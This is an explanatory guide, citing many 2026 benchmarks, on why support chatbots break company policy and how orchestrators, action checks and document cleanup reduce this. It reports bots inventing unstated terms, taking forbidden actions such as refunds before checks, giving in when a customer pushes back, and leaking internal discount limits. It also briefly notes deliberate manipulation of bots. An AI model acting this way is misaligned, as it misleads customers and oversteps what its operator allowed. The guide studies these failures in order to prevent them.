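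The last step is to run the same conversations again, several times each, with the old rules and the new ones. If the bot uses a small model, the test should include a version of the rules that a stronger model has rewritten as a checklist, after a person has confirmed that it keeps every exception. A rule that still fails when it is the only one that applies needs different wording, a better model or software to enforce it, because shortening the rest of the list will not help.

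## When documents, training and the customer pull against the policy

A bot can find the right rule, have few others to follow and still break it. Its answer also depends on the common business practice that the model learned in training, other documents, the bot's own earlier messages and what the customer wants, and any of these can conflict with the company's rule. If the documents contain no rule for the case, those influences alone determine the answer.

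### Unusual rules and learned habits

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 21 days and its whole rulebook is in the bot's input. A customer writes, "My boots arrived 25 days ago. Can I still send them back?" The bot replies, "Yes, you're still within our 30-day return window." The 30-day figure isn't in the rulebook. It comes from the bot's training text, where 30-day windows are common.

A rough calculation shows why the bot is more likely to get unusual rules wrong. Suppose that without the rulebook the model would give "30" sixty times the probability of "21". If the rulebook multiplies the odds in favour of "21" by 6,000, they become 100 to 1, and the bot gives the wrong figure about 1% of the time. If training favours neither of two amounts for a fee, the same multiplication makes the odds 6,000 to 1 in favour of the correct one, and the error rate is below 0.02%.

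Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how often a model gives up a learned answer when a passage contradicts it. They paired each of 3,629 questions about news events with short passages, including one that gave a false answer. About half the questions concerned events from before the models' training ended, so a model had often learned the true answer. Lai and Huang count adopting the false answer as a failure. For a company with an unusual rule that contradicts what the model has learned, the rate at which the model adopts the passage's answer is closer to a success rate, because the bot is supposed to follow the rule anyway.

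The table shows how often each model adopted the passage's answer. For the first two columns, the prompt told the model to give whichever answer it believed. For the last column, the prompt told the model to use the passage as its main source, but to check first whether the passage was trustworthy.

| Model | Later events, own judgement | Earlier events, own judgement | Earlier events, passage first after a check |
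|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 79.9% | 86.8% |

A fee for the company's own Plus plan resembles the later events, because the model learned no competing answer in training. A return window is more like the earlier events. The comparison is imperfect, since a general habit differs from a memorised fact about the news, but it suggests testing rules like the return window first.

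When the passage was true, the check cut GPT-5.1's correct answers on earlier events from 92.3% to 62.5%, and nearly all the lost answers became refusals. A simpler prompt, which told the models to prefer the passage in any conflict without checking it, raised adoption to about 97% in all five models on the 902 most recent questions. Lai and Huang did not try that prompt on earlier events, where the models' prior knowledge would have been hardest to override. Still, a support prompt should state that the company's documents override general knowledge and should not ask the bot to judge whether they are trustworthy.

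Models are also less likely to follow a text they see after they have answered. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer and the sentence came afterwards as a new source, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones. Full loading has a small advantage here because it puts the rules before the conversation, while a bot that has to search may answer from memory first and look up the rule afterwards.

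Following a rulebook takes more than adopting one sentence. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 sets of documents that experts wrote with invented, altered or little-known content, such as the laws of a fictional country and manuals for new products. The documents averaged only about 10,000 tokens, but the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved just 23.7% of the tasks. Depending on the model, 55 to 66% of the failures involved ignoring something in the documents and 60 to 66% involved misapplying something, with many involving both.

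In one of these tasks, a user wants to send hazardous goods by drone and skip the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. Its reply looked responsible, but the alternative it proposed left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance, which was in the manual, and never filled in the drone's number.

The low scores partly reflect strict grading, since an answer had to meet all of its criteria, about 17 on average. The scores also don't measure how many errors came from learned habits. But missing information was not the main problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements in these tasks to the task or its documents. Twelve existing methods for helping models learn from documents did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

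On simple tasks, models can override a habit quite well. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked models who had won football shootouts with altered rules, such as a point for every miss. Older models without extended reasoning were right around 90% of the time, and the two reasoning models were always right. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made the results worse, so it is worth testing examples before relying on them to teach a chatbot an unusual rule.

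To find the rules at risk, a builder can ask the bot common questions with no documents loaded. If it confidently gives an answer that differs from the rulebook, that rule needs an explicit statement such as "Returns: 21 days from delivery, which is shorter than at many shops." It is better to leave out the usual 30 days, which would add a similar figure to the input. Some errors will remain. Even with the most effective prompt in *FutureBench*, about 3% of answers did not adopt the passage's claim.

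### Documents that contradict one another

A customer in Germany asks, "Who pays if I send the lamp back?" The bot replies, "Return postage is $8, which we'll deduct from your refund." This is correct for American customers, but the current German page makes returns free, and an outdated German page sets a charge of €5. All three pages match the question, and a model doesn't automatically favour the current German one.

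Models often fail to notice such contradictions. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 983 test cases built from the logs of business systems that answer questions from documents, including 309 in which the documents contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 13 models, recognised the contradiction in 44.3% of those 309 cases, compared with 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.5% for GPT-4.1. A bot that misses the contradiction will give one of the conflicting answers with no sign of doubt.

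All 13 models recognised more contradictions in cases where the prompt explained how to handle them. Miao and colleagues did not assign these instructions at random, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves. A support bot that notices a contradiction must still work out which rule applies, because that is what the customer needs to know.

The order of conflicting pages may influence which one the model follows. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured evidence that came earlier in the input, even though their internal activity contained a signal that the evidence conflicted. The researchers propose adjusting this activity while the model runs, but a company using a commercial model through a provider usually cannot do that. Models in other tests made the best use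 of evidence near the end, so putting the current version of a page first or last is not certain to work.

Search alone does not solve the problem. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company extends a deadline from 30 to 60 days, a search by meaning rates both versions almost equally relevant. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a search for a question about version 15.14.0 of a programming tool also returned passages about versions 14 and 16. Taking versions into account during the search raised accuracy on the paper's test questions from 58% to 90%. Full loading has no search step, so someone has to sort out the versions beforehand.

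Deleting the old version is not always possible, because it may still apply to earlier orders, such as a lamp bought in February. In that case, one rule with dates is safer than two documents: "Orders before 1 March: 30 days. Orders from 1 March: 21 days." The bot then needs the order date, which it can look up. For regional rules, the software can load only the pages for the customer's country.

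When several versions of a document have to stay, the bot can compare them before it answers. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses two model calls for this. The first lists the answer each document supports, with the key evidence, and the second chooses the answer that was correct in a given year. A company would have to add each document's effective date and region to the list, and customers would wait longer for a reply.

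*ContextNest* (2026) describes an easy-to-copy test that uses six current documents, an outdated version of each that differs on five specific facts, and one question for each of the 30 facts. A builder can ask such questions with and without the outdated versions loaded. The test does not show which of two conflicting current pages is right, so whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide.

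### Questions the documents do not answer

A customer asks, "Does the warranty cover the charger too?" The documents describe a two-year warranty on the device and do not mention chargers. The bot replies, "Yes, the two-year warranty covers all accessories." This answer is plausible and fits the surrounding text, but the company never promised to cover accessories.

Researchers call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study as finding that strong models often invent an answer when the context is insufficient instead of declining. Miao and colleagues tested this with 227 cases in which the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly declining 42.7% of the time, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did worst, at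 6.6%.

Instructions about missing information clearly helped only two of the 13 models, although instructions about contradictions had helped all of them. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because both sides of a contradiction are in the text, while noticing a gap requires the model to judge whether the evidence is complete and keep its general knowledge out of the answer. An instruction such as "If you don't know, say so" is therefore a weak safeguard.

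A more specific prohibition may work better. The shop bot simulated in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) must not state any return period, condition or cost that is missing from the written policy. This gives the model specific things to check, whereas a "don't know" instruction leaves it to assess its own knowledge. The prohibition still needs testing on the company's own questions.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a working support department. The researchers built a bot for T-Tech's referral programme, which rewards customers for inviting friends. They first split 2,760 replies by human staff into 8,680 factual claims and checked each one against the knowledge base and customer records available to the bot. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support, and 45.2% of the replies relied on something the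 bot could not verify. About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which product documentation would not supply.

Stoianov and colleagues also tested full loading. With search, 17.5% of GPT-5.5's written answers contained an unsupported or distorted statement or broke a rule about what to tell customers. With the entire knowledge base of 47,000 tokens in the input, the share was 17.1%. Full loading made almost no difference in this direct test, although the test covered only one programme with a fairly small knowledge base. Asking GPT-5.5 to check and revise each answer lowered the rate to 15.8%, but the revised answers addressed the customer's need slightly less often.

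Training helped more. A smaller model trained to make only supported claims had an 8.6% error rate. In a live test with about 17,500 conversations for each bot, it closed 80.8% of them without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversation segments they examined. These are T-Tech's results for its own system, but they show that a bot can give imperfect answers and still clearly improve on the one it replaces.

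The banking-software vendor Backbase reports a similar result for a model it trained partly on questions with no correct answer. According to *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026), the model resolved 7.1 percentage points more queries than GPT-4.1 over seven months and 3,297 interactions at a large American financial institution. It declined 12% of questions, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.3% for the same model before this training. Backbase sells the product, and GPT-4.1 was already an old model. The more useful finding is that declining more often does not necessarily make a bot more or less helpful, because it has to decline the right questions.

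In other cases, the documents cover a subject without settling it. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a customer who wants to exchange a defective helmet for an identical one, under a policy that describes exchanges for a "different product option". A bot that follows the wording refuses, which is probably not what the company intended. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests bots on return requests for which the policy has several defensible readings. Two customers with the same problem may then get different answers, neither clearly wrong. Only the company can fix this, by choosing a reading and writing it into the policy.

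A company can find many gaps before launch by repeating T-Tech's check on a few hundred old replies from its staff. Each unsupported claim points to a missing rule, a missing customer record or something that staff should not have said. It also helps to state the exclusions customers ask about, such as "The warranty does not cover chargers", because a model handles a stated exclusion more easily than missing information. For questions that still have no answer, the prompt should name the next step, such as a transfer to a particular team.

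### Rules that fade during a conversation

A shop refunds opened items only if they are defective. A customer reports that her new kettle leaks, and the bot correctly refunds it. Three messages later she writes, "I've opened the toaster as well and I don't like the colour." The bot replies, "No problem, I've refunded the toaster too." The rule has not changed, but the input now includes an example of the bot refunding an opened item.

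*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examined this mechanism in small models that run on a user's device. The model decided which items in a queue to release. Correctly releasing an exception that resembled a forbidden item made the model more likely to break the rule later. A single exception was enough in most of the affected models. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of the effect, more than restating the rule did. In the shop, the software could add "toaster: opened, not defective" to the customer's message. Larger models may be less susceptible.

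Models also follow rules less well as a conversation goes on, even when no exception has occurred. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns with 11 models. During the conversation, the user gave rules about the form of the replies. With one rule from the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. With three rules from the start it fell by 38%, and when the user added them one at a time it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three and 40% when they were added one at a time.

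Replacing a rule with a new one brought accuracy back to the level of the first turn, but it then fell faster than before. This suggests that a freshly stated rule has more influence than an old one. An earlier test, MMMT-IF, supports this. Kutomanov reports that in conversations where rules accumulated, its models followed 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points. The models date from 2024, so the gain may now be smaller.

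A support bot has some protection against this, because its rules stay in the system prompt and few customers write 50 messages. In *SEQUOR*, the software shortened any history that outgrew a model's window, which could have removed the original rules. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized open models. The figures therefore exaggerate the likely drift of a strong commercial model over ten turns. But a company whose conversations run long should check whether the bot still follows its rules near the end.

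Repeating every rule on every turn would again put too many rules in one prompt, so a reminder should hold only the most critical rules and the current facts of the case. Even with reminders, each new reply depends on the bot's earlier answers as well as on the rules. If an earlier answer was wrong, the software or a human should correct it explicitly in the conversation.

### Customers who argue, doubt or give up

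In the largest recent test, customers' behaviour mostly caused a different sort of failure from the one companies worry about, in which a bot gives in when a customer objects. For example, a bot refuses a refund, and the customer writes, "That's ridiculous. Your colleague promised me my money back." The bot then replies, "I'm sorry about the confusion. I've issued your refund."

In *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models play customers with different habits. Its customer-service part has 132 policy cases. In 71, the bot must approve or refuse a request by rule, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. In 12 others the customer misremembers a fact, in 10 the bot must verify an identity, and in 5 the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. To complete a case, the bot must make the required checks before reaching the correct decision, and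 end the conversation as the policy prescribes.

Each case ran with a neutral customer and with eight others. The table shows how each customer's behaviour changed the share of completed cases, averaged over the 14 models with full records.

| The customer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wants the reason for the outcome | −7.5 |
| Gives up early | −7.2 |
| Asks several questions at once | −4.6 |
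| Wants side effects explained | −3.8 |
| Wants to hear other options | −1.8 |
| Wants exact amounts and dates | −0.7 |
| Becomes frustrated at a refusal | −0.5 |
| Doubts their own statements | +0.7 |

Polite requests for an explanation hurt the bots' performance most, while frustration hardly affected it. The bots' decisions stayed fairly stable, with errors in 8.3% of conversations with the neutral customer and 7.7 to 11.5% with the others. The main change was in how the conversations ended. Only 1.3% of neutral conversations failed because of the ending alone, compared with 9.0% when the customer wanted a reason and 7.7% when the customer gave up early.

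Customers who gave up early often left before the bot had finished. After certain refusals, the policy required the bot to take a phone number and notify a manager, but the customer had already written "never mind". In the 34 cases that required a manager, completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. Customers who wanted a reason prompted unnecessary offers to involve a manager. The bot had already approved and carried out their request, but it made the offer when they asked why the problem had occurred. This happened in 31.2% of their approved cases, compared with 3.8% for neutral customers.

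A builder can address both problems in the written procedure. If a refusal requires a callback, the bot should ask for the phone number in the same message as the refusal. For approved requests, the builder should specify what the bot may say about the cause and tell it to close the case afterwards. Some customers will still leave without giving a number, and the bot may skip a step unless software enforces the order.

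False statements are harder to assess. When the customer misremembered a fact, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 96.2% of the cases and GLM 5.3 Flash only 21.2%. GLM usually refused correctly, but it did so before recording the customer's membership level, which the policy required it to do first. More worryingly, when customers doubted something they had said themselves, the bots made the check they needed in 86% of the scored conversations where the policy already required one, but in only 26% of the others. In τ-Banking, too, some bots accepted a customer's claim when they could have looked it up. The rulebook should therefore name the facts that the bot must verify in the company's records, whatever the customer says.

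The small effect of frustration is weak evidence about pressure such as an invented promise from a colleague, because none of the eight customers invented one. The financial-advice part of *PersonaChatBench* gives more reason for concern. In one case, a client challenged a recommendation without adding any facts, and the models withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had matched the experts' preference.

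One likely difference is that financial advice leaves more room for judgement than a refund rule. In a pilot that tested one model on the customer-service cases, customers' behaviour changed the outcome only where the policy allowed the bot to offer a manager after a refusal. Deng and colleagues built their final set mainly from such cases, so the average effect on ordinary support questions is probably smaller than in the table. A company can reduce the room for argument by replacing "exceptions are possible" with the conditions for an exception and the name of the team that decides. It should also define what counts as new information, so that a receipt gives the bot a reason to change its answer but a repeated demand does not.

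Some people will try to manipulate the bot. Careful instructions make this harder but cannot rule it out, so the bot should not have access to information or actions that a manipulator could use to cause serious harm.

### Internal notes that reach customers

A customer asks, "Is 10% really the best discount you can give me?" The bot replies, "I can offer 10% now. Our agents may go up to 20% for customers who are about to cancel." The reply is accurate and comes from the company's documents. The company loaded its retention guide along with the public price list, and an instruction to answer from the documents gives the bot no reason to treat them differently.

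This can happen without any trickery. In T-Tech's referral programme, the inviter and the invited customer can receive different bonuses, and Stoianov and colleagues counted it as an error when the chatbot told the invited customer about the inviter's bonus. When they added a training penalty for breaking such rules, the overall error rate fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. That rate includes other kinds of errors, so it does not measure how much disclosure fell.

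Companies often instruct the bot not to reveal internal information. The example prompt for an online shop in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) forbids the bot to reveal its instructions, profit margins, customer lists or codes meant for staff. As with any instruction, the bot may not follow it. The bot also has to recognise which information is internal, and that is difficult if a page mixes public terms with notes to staff.

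Removing the text is more reliable, because a bot cannot repeat a margin that was never in its input. Before loading a file, someone should check whether the company would be happy for the bot to quote each paragraph to a customer. Staff manuals usually need splitting, with the public rule in one file and the reasons, limits and workarounds in another.

Some of the bot's decisions depend on confidential rules, such as who qualifies for the 20% discount. The company can have ordinary software check the conditions and send the model only the offer for that customer. The bot can then state the offer but has no hidden limit to reveal.

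## Moving the script out of the prompt and into software

A company can move parts of its script out of the prompt and into software. For example, software can decide who qualifies for a discount and give the model only the result. The model still does the work that needs language, such as interpreting "it came smashed", while ordinary software supplies whatever must not vary. Fixing every answer this way would make the chatbot as rigid as a phone menu, so the company first has to decide which parts of the script must be fixed.

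### Sorting the script

One reply often mixes parts that may vary with parts that may not, so it is better to sort individual statements and actions than whole topics. For each one, somebody who knows the policy can ask four questions:

1. Would an accurate paraphrase be a failure? If so, the wording is fixed.
2. Does the bot move money, change a record or reveal personal data, or must something else happen first? If so, the steps are fixed.
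3. Does the statement contain a price, date or condition that has to be right? If so, the facts are fixed.
4. Are all three answers no? Then the model can phrase it freely.

| What is fixed | Example | Mechanism | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Apologising for a late parcel, suggesting a gift | Free generation | Writes the whole answer |
| Facts | The $25 cancellation fee | Software looks up the value and inserts it | Writes the sentence around it |
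| Steps | An identity check before a refund | An orchestrator | Talks the customer through the current step |
| Wording | A disclosure from the legal department | Software prints a stored text | Selects the text, unless software can do that too |

An orchestrator is ordinary software that tracks the stage of a procedure and controls the model's input and which actions it can take next. For example, it can withhold the refund tool until the customer has proved their identity.

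Some evidence supports letting the model interpret a request while software determines what happens next. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models in six customer-service scenarios. The models classified requests accurately but often failed to work out the correct next action.

### A refund request from start to finish

Take the shop that charges $25 for cancelling after dispatch. A customer writes, "hi, cancelled the blender but it had already shipped, can i get my money back and what will it cost me". The shop could handle her request like this:

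1. The model classifies the message as a refund after a cancellation.
2. The orchestrator starts the refund procedure at the identity check. Software sends a code to the email address on the order, and the model asks for it in its own words. It has no refund tool yet.
3. Software compares the code she enters with the one it sent and records that her identity is confirmed.
4. Software reads the order. The blender cost $80, and she cancelled it a day after dispatch, so the fee is $25 and the refund is $55.
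5. The model explains the amounts and asks whether to go ahead. She presses a button to agree, and software issues the refund.
6. The model drafts the final message with placeholders for the amounts. Software fills them in and adds the required sentence.

The customer reads: "All done, and sorry the blender didn't work out. We've deducted the $25 fee for cancelling after dispatch, so you'll get $55 back. Your refund will reach your original payment method within 10 business days." The model wrote the first sentence freely. The second combines the model's words with amounts from the shop's records, and the third is the stored text.

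This bot cannot issue the refund before the identity check or paraphrase the required sentence. But the model could still write "$20" instead of using the placeholder, or promise the money by tomorrow. Software can easily reject a draft that contains an amount outside the placeholders. A false promise is harder to catch, so a cautious shop might use a template for the entire confirmation instead of having the model write it.

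### What a guarantee covers

Storing approved answers guarantees their wording, but the model can still choose the wrong one. If it chooses correctly 97% of the time, 3% of customers get the approved answer to a different question, or 150 people in 5,000 conversations a month. A reviewer may not notice the mistake, because the text is well written and correct for some other case.

The shop can reduce these errors by giving the model fewer choices. Suppose the shop has separate refund, exchange and warranty texts for four countries, 12 in all. Software can read the country from the order, so the model only has to choose among three topics. The model should also be able to answer "none of these", which sends the customer to a person.

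Guarantees about actions have limits too. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a simulated airline, shop and phone company in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Their software checks every action the bot proposes before it runs, using company records and a log of earlier events. A claim in the conversation that the customer has agreed doesn't count. Five fairly small Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the software and none with it.

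The proof shows that the software allows only actions that satisfy the written rules, but not that those rules capture the whole policy. When a language model checked the conversations against the original policy, it flagged a violation in 9.7% of those without the software and 5.6% of those with it. Some of these flags may be the model's mistakes, but it also checked for requirements that the researchers had not turned into code.

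A check on the final action also doesn't ensure that the customer received the notices they should have received earlier. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The model prepared each case, and software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 14%.

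In one example, a customer disputes a bank transaction by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, the US rule Regulation E requires it to say so and give the address. A bot can file the dispute correctly without ever telling the customer this. GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether it submitted cases itself or left that to software. Excluding the checks on submission itself, 18.3% of runs passed on both outcome and process when the model submitted cases, and 20.8% when software did. A language model judged part of the process and disagreed with an expert in about 12% of a sample, so the 14% is approximate. For a required notice like the one about written confirmation, the orchestrator could print the stored text before it lets the customer confirm.

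### The whole procedure or one step at a time

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, January 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a test that compares a bot that has the whole procedure in its prompt with one that gets a single step at a time. IVR, or interactive voice response, is the technical name for phone menus. The test uses 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telephone services.

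Each procedure is a flowchart. A language model drafted ten of them, and five contact-centre workers reviewed each one. All five approved four of the procedures, and the researchers used three. Each step describes the task, the tools it requires and the conditions for moving on. In the loan procedure, for example, a risk tool returns either "acceptable" or "high", and each result leads to a different next step.

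The first bot received the entire flowchart as if-then statements, along with every tool. The second received only the current step and its tools from an orchestrator. After each tool call, the orchestrator evaluated the conditions in code and replaced the prompt with the next step.

A conversation scored zero if it had a missing, extra or misplaced tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of details, such as customer numbers, that the bot passed to the tools correctly. The table shows the average score, first with the whole procedure in the prompt and then with the orchestrator.

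| Model | Everything in order | A tool fails | Information missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

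The orchestrator helped the two GPT-4o models only when something went wrong. If a credit check fails, the bot should stop, but bots given the whole procedure often carried on to the next step. The orchestrator makes this much harder because the model can't call the later tools. A builder who tests only smooth conversations could easily conclude that an orchestrator is unnecessary.

Missing information remained difficult even with the orchestrator, because the model still has to detect what the customer hasn't provided. Some bots filled in missing values with examples from the tool's description. One entered the description's credit score of 700 although the customer had given 720.

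GPT-4o mini with the orchestrator also scored higher than GPT-4o with the whole procedure in its prompt, 0.649 to 0.564, so a company may be able to use a cheaper model. But all four models tested date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells such systems and runs this design on more than 6,000 calls a day. They do not report error rates for those calls.

### Results with newer models

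Tests on newer models have produced conflicting results about how much an orchestrator helps. The strongest result against it comes from Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on travel booking, technical support for the video-calling program Zoom, and insurance claims, with 200 conversations for each subject under each design. In travel booking, the bot failed in 11.5% of conversations with the whole procedure in the prompt and 24% with an orchestrator. The corresponding failure rates were 0.5% and 9% for Zoom support, and 5% and 17% for insurance claims.

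Unlike the orchestrator in JourneyBench, that one made another call to the model to choose the path wherever the procedure branched, so a misreading could send the whole conversation the wrong way. The bots had no tools to call, and even the longest procedure was only about 4,000 tokens. Language models graded the conversations. The result is good evidence that a strong model can follow a short procedure from its prompt, and that using a model to choose the path can do harm. It is weak evidence about how a bot would perform when it issues refunds with a 120,000-token rulebook in its input.

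In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared giving a model the full procedure with using a system that released one step at a time. Across 15,475 trials with four openly available models, releasing one step at a time raised the share of runs that followed the procedure from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. However, the share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three larger models.

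Some of the lost answers had been correct only by luck or inference. In a task about verifying businesses, 31 to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had skipped the procedure. When the models were given one step at a time, that share fell to 0 to 8%. A company that must be able to show it made the checks may accept slightly lower accuracy.

The gain in procedure-following does not always hold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, two of the larger models did worse when given one step at a time. Accuracy also fell by about 22 points on a video-classification procedure with many branches, where the model needed to look ahead. Their software released steps in order and, unlike the JourneyBench orchestrator, did not use tool results to choose a branch.

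In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a different arrangement with GPT-5.4. After each customer message, a second model reads the conversation and finds the first incomplete step in a flowchart. Ordinary code stores that position, and the bot receives a note about what to do next. The share of tasks that the bot passed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across airline, shop and phone company tasks.

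Most of the phone company's improvement required both the flowchart and something outside the bot to track it. For each business, the table shows the share of 40 tasks that the bot passed in all four attempts.

| Arrangement | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no guide | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Flowchart added to the bot's own prompt | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Second model tracks progress using the policy text | 57.5% | 35.0% |
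| Second model tracks progress using the flowchart | 72.5% | 67.5% |

On the full set of 114 shop tasks, however, the guide raised the score only from 59.6% to 61.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results differed because about half of the phone company's requirements concerned the order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault, giving an instruction and then checking that it worked, compared with fewer than 4% of the shop's.

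A company with long troubleshooting or verification procedures therefore stands to gain the most from an orchestrator. A company whose script is mostly separate rules about fees and eligibility can probably leave the procedure in the prompt and use software only to look up values and check actions.

### Checking actions and drafts

Software can also check what the bot proposes before it takes effect. It compares a proposed action, such as a refund, with the company's records, and it holds a drafted reply until the check is complete.

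Action checks are worth having even with a strong model. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt but still carried out forbidden actions in 13 to 15% of the episodes designed to test this. Other models without special training let through 10 to 17% when they checked the same proposals, and a model trained for checking let through about 8%. If a company can write a rule such as "no refund before the identity check" as code, it doesn't have to accept an error rate like this.

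The timing of the check also matters. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model to review each proposed change to a customer's account and return a correction. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it raised the share of airline tasks passed in all four attempts from 46% to 58%. The share for phone company tasks rose only from 19% to 20%, because many of the required steps come before any account change.

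When a check blocks an action, the refusal should name the rule the model broke. Sankar and colleagues compared a plain refusal with one that named the rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. The more detailed refusal raised the success rate for four of the five models. Overall success was 70.9% with the detailed refusal, 68.9% with the plain one, and 72.7% with no checks.

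Ordinary software can confirm that a draft contains a required sentence word for word, that every amount matches the order, and that there are no unapproved links. It cannot reliably tell whether "we'll sort this out for you" promises a refund. A person or another model has to judge that, and models make mistakes. In the test by Elder and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B chose among five rewrites and judged correctly only 73% of the time whether a draft followed an instruction. When software that could check every instruction exactly made the choice instead, the share of instructions followed rose from 70% to 75%.

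A check that is usually right can still hold up many good replies. Suppose 5% of 5,000 drafts contain an error, and a checking model catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct drafts. It catches 225 bad drafts, misses 25 and stops about 238 good ones. More than half of the flagged drafts are correct, so sending them all to staff would waste a lot of time. The bot could rewrite a flagged draft once and involve a person only if the second version also fails the check.

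Draft checks also make customers wait, because the software cannot show the reply while the model is still writing it. Exact checks make sense on every message, and model checks only on topics where a false promise would be expensive.

### Companies that have added fixed logic

Salesforce has explained in unusual detail why it added fixed logic to Agentforce, its product for building support bots. In October 2025 it announced Agent Script, a language that combines instructions to a model with ordinary program logic. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) gives refunds and loan applications as examples of tasks that have to follow strict steps. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) explains that a company can prompt a model to verify customers before sharing order details, but the prompt can't guarantee that the model will do so every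 time.

In a guide for software architects, Salesforce admits that its earlier design left every decision to the model. The same request could be handled differently from one time to the next, and bots sometimes sent customers back to steps they had already completed. Even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls. In the new design, which became generally available in February 2026, code handles conditions and sequences, and the model handles interpretation and conversation.

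The guide's main example is a bank transfer. The bot collects the two account numbers and the amount, and code checks that these are valid and that the amount is within the transfer limit. The model's tool list doesn't include the transfer tool until the checks pass. The guide warns builders never to let the model set the variable that unlocks the tool, because that would bring back the uncertainty they were trying to remove.

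Fixed logic can also fail. In Agent Script, code meant to run after the model's reply does not run if the model has displayed certain tool results directly to the customer. If a builder puts an essential check there, it may not always run.

Press reports were blunter about Salesforce's reasons. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, product-marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Bots also lost focus when customers asked distracting questions.

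Salesforce disputes that it has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan interviewed Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, who said the company wanted more control over how bots carry out complex processes. In finance and healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay." His example was the recruitment company Adecco, whose bots can talk naturally with job candidates but have to follow the screening process precisely.

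*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, a trade blog post that defends the change, describes problems at other customers. Vivint, a home-security company, found that its bot was not sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions, and some companies' bots skipped steps when given more than eight instructions. These reports are second-hand, and Salesforce has a product to sell. They explain why Salesforce changed its design but give no error rates from before and after the change.

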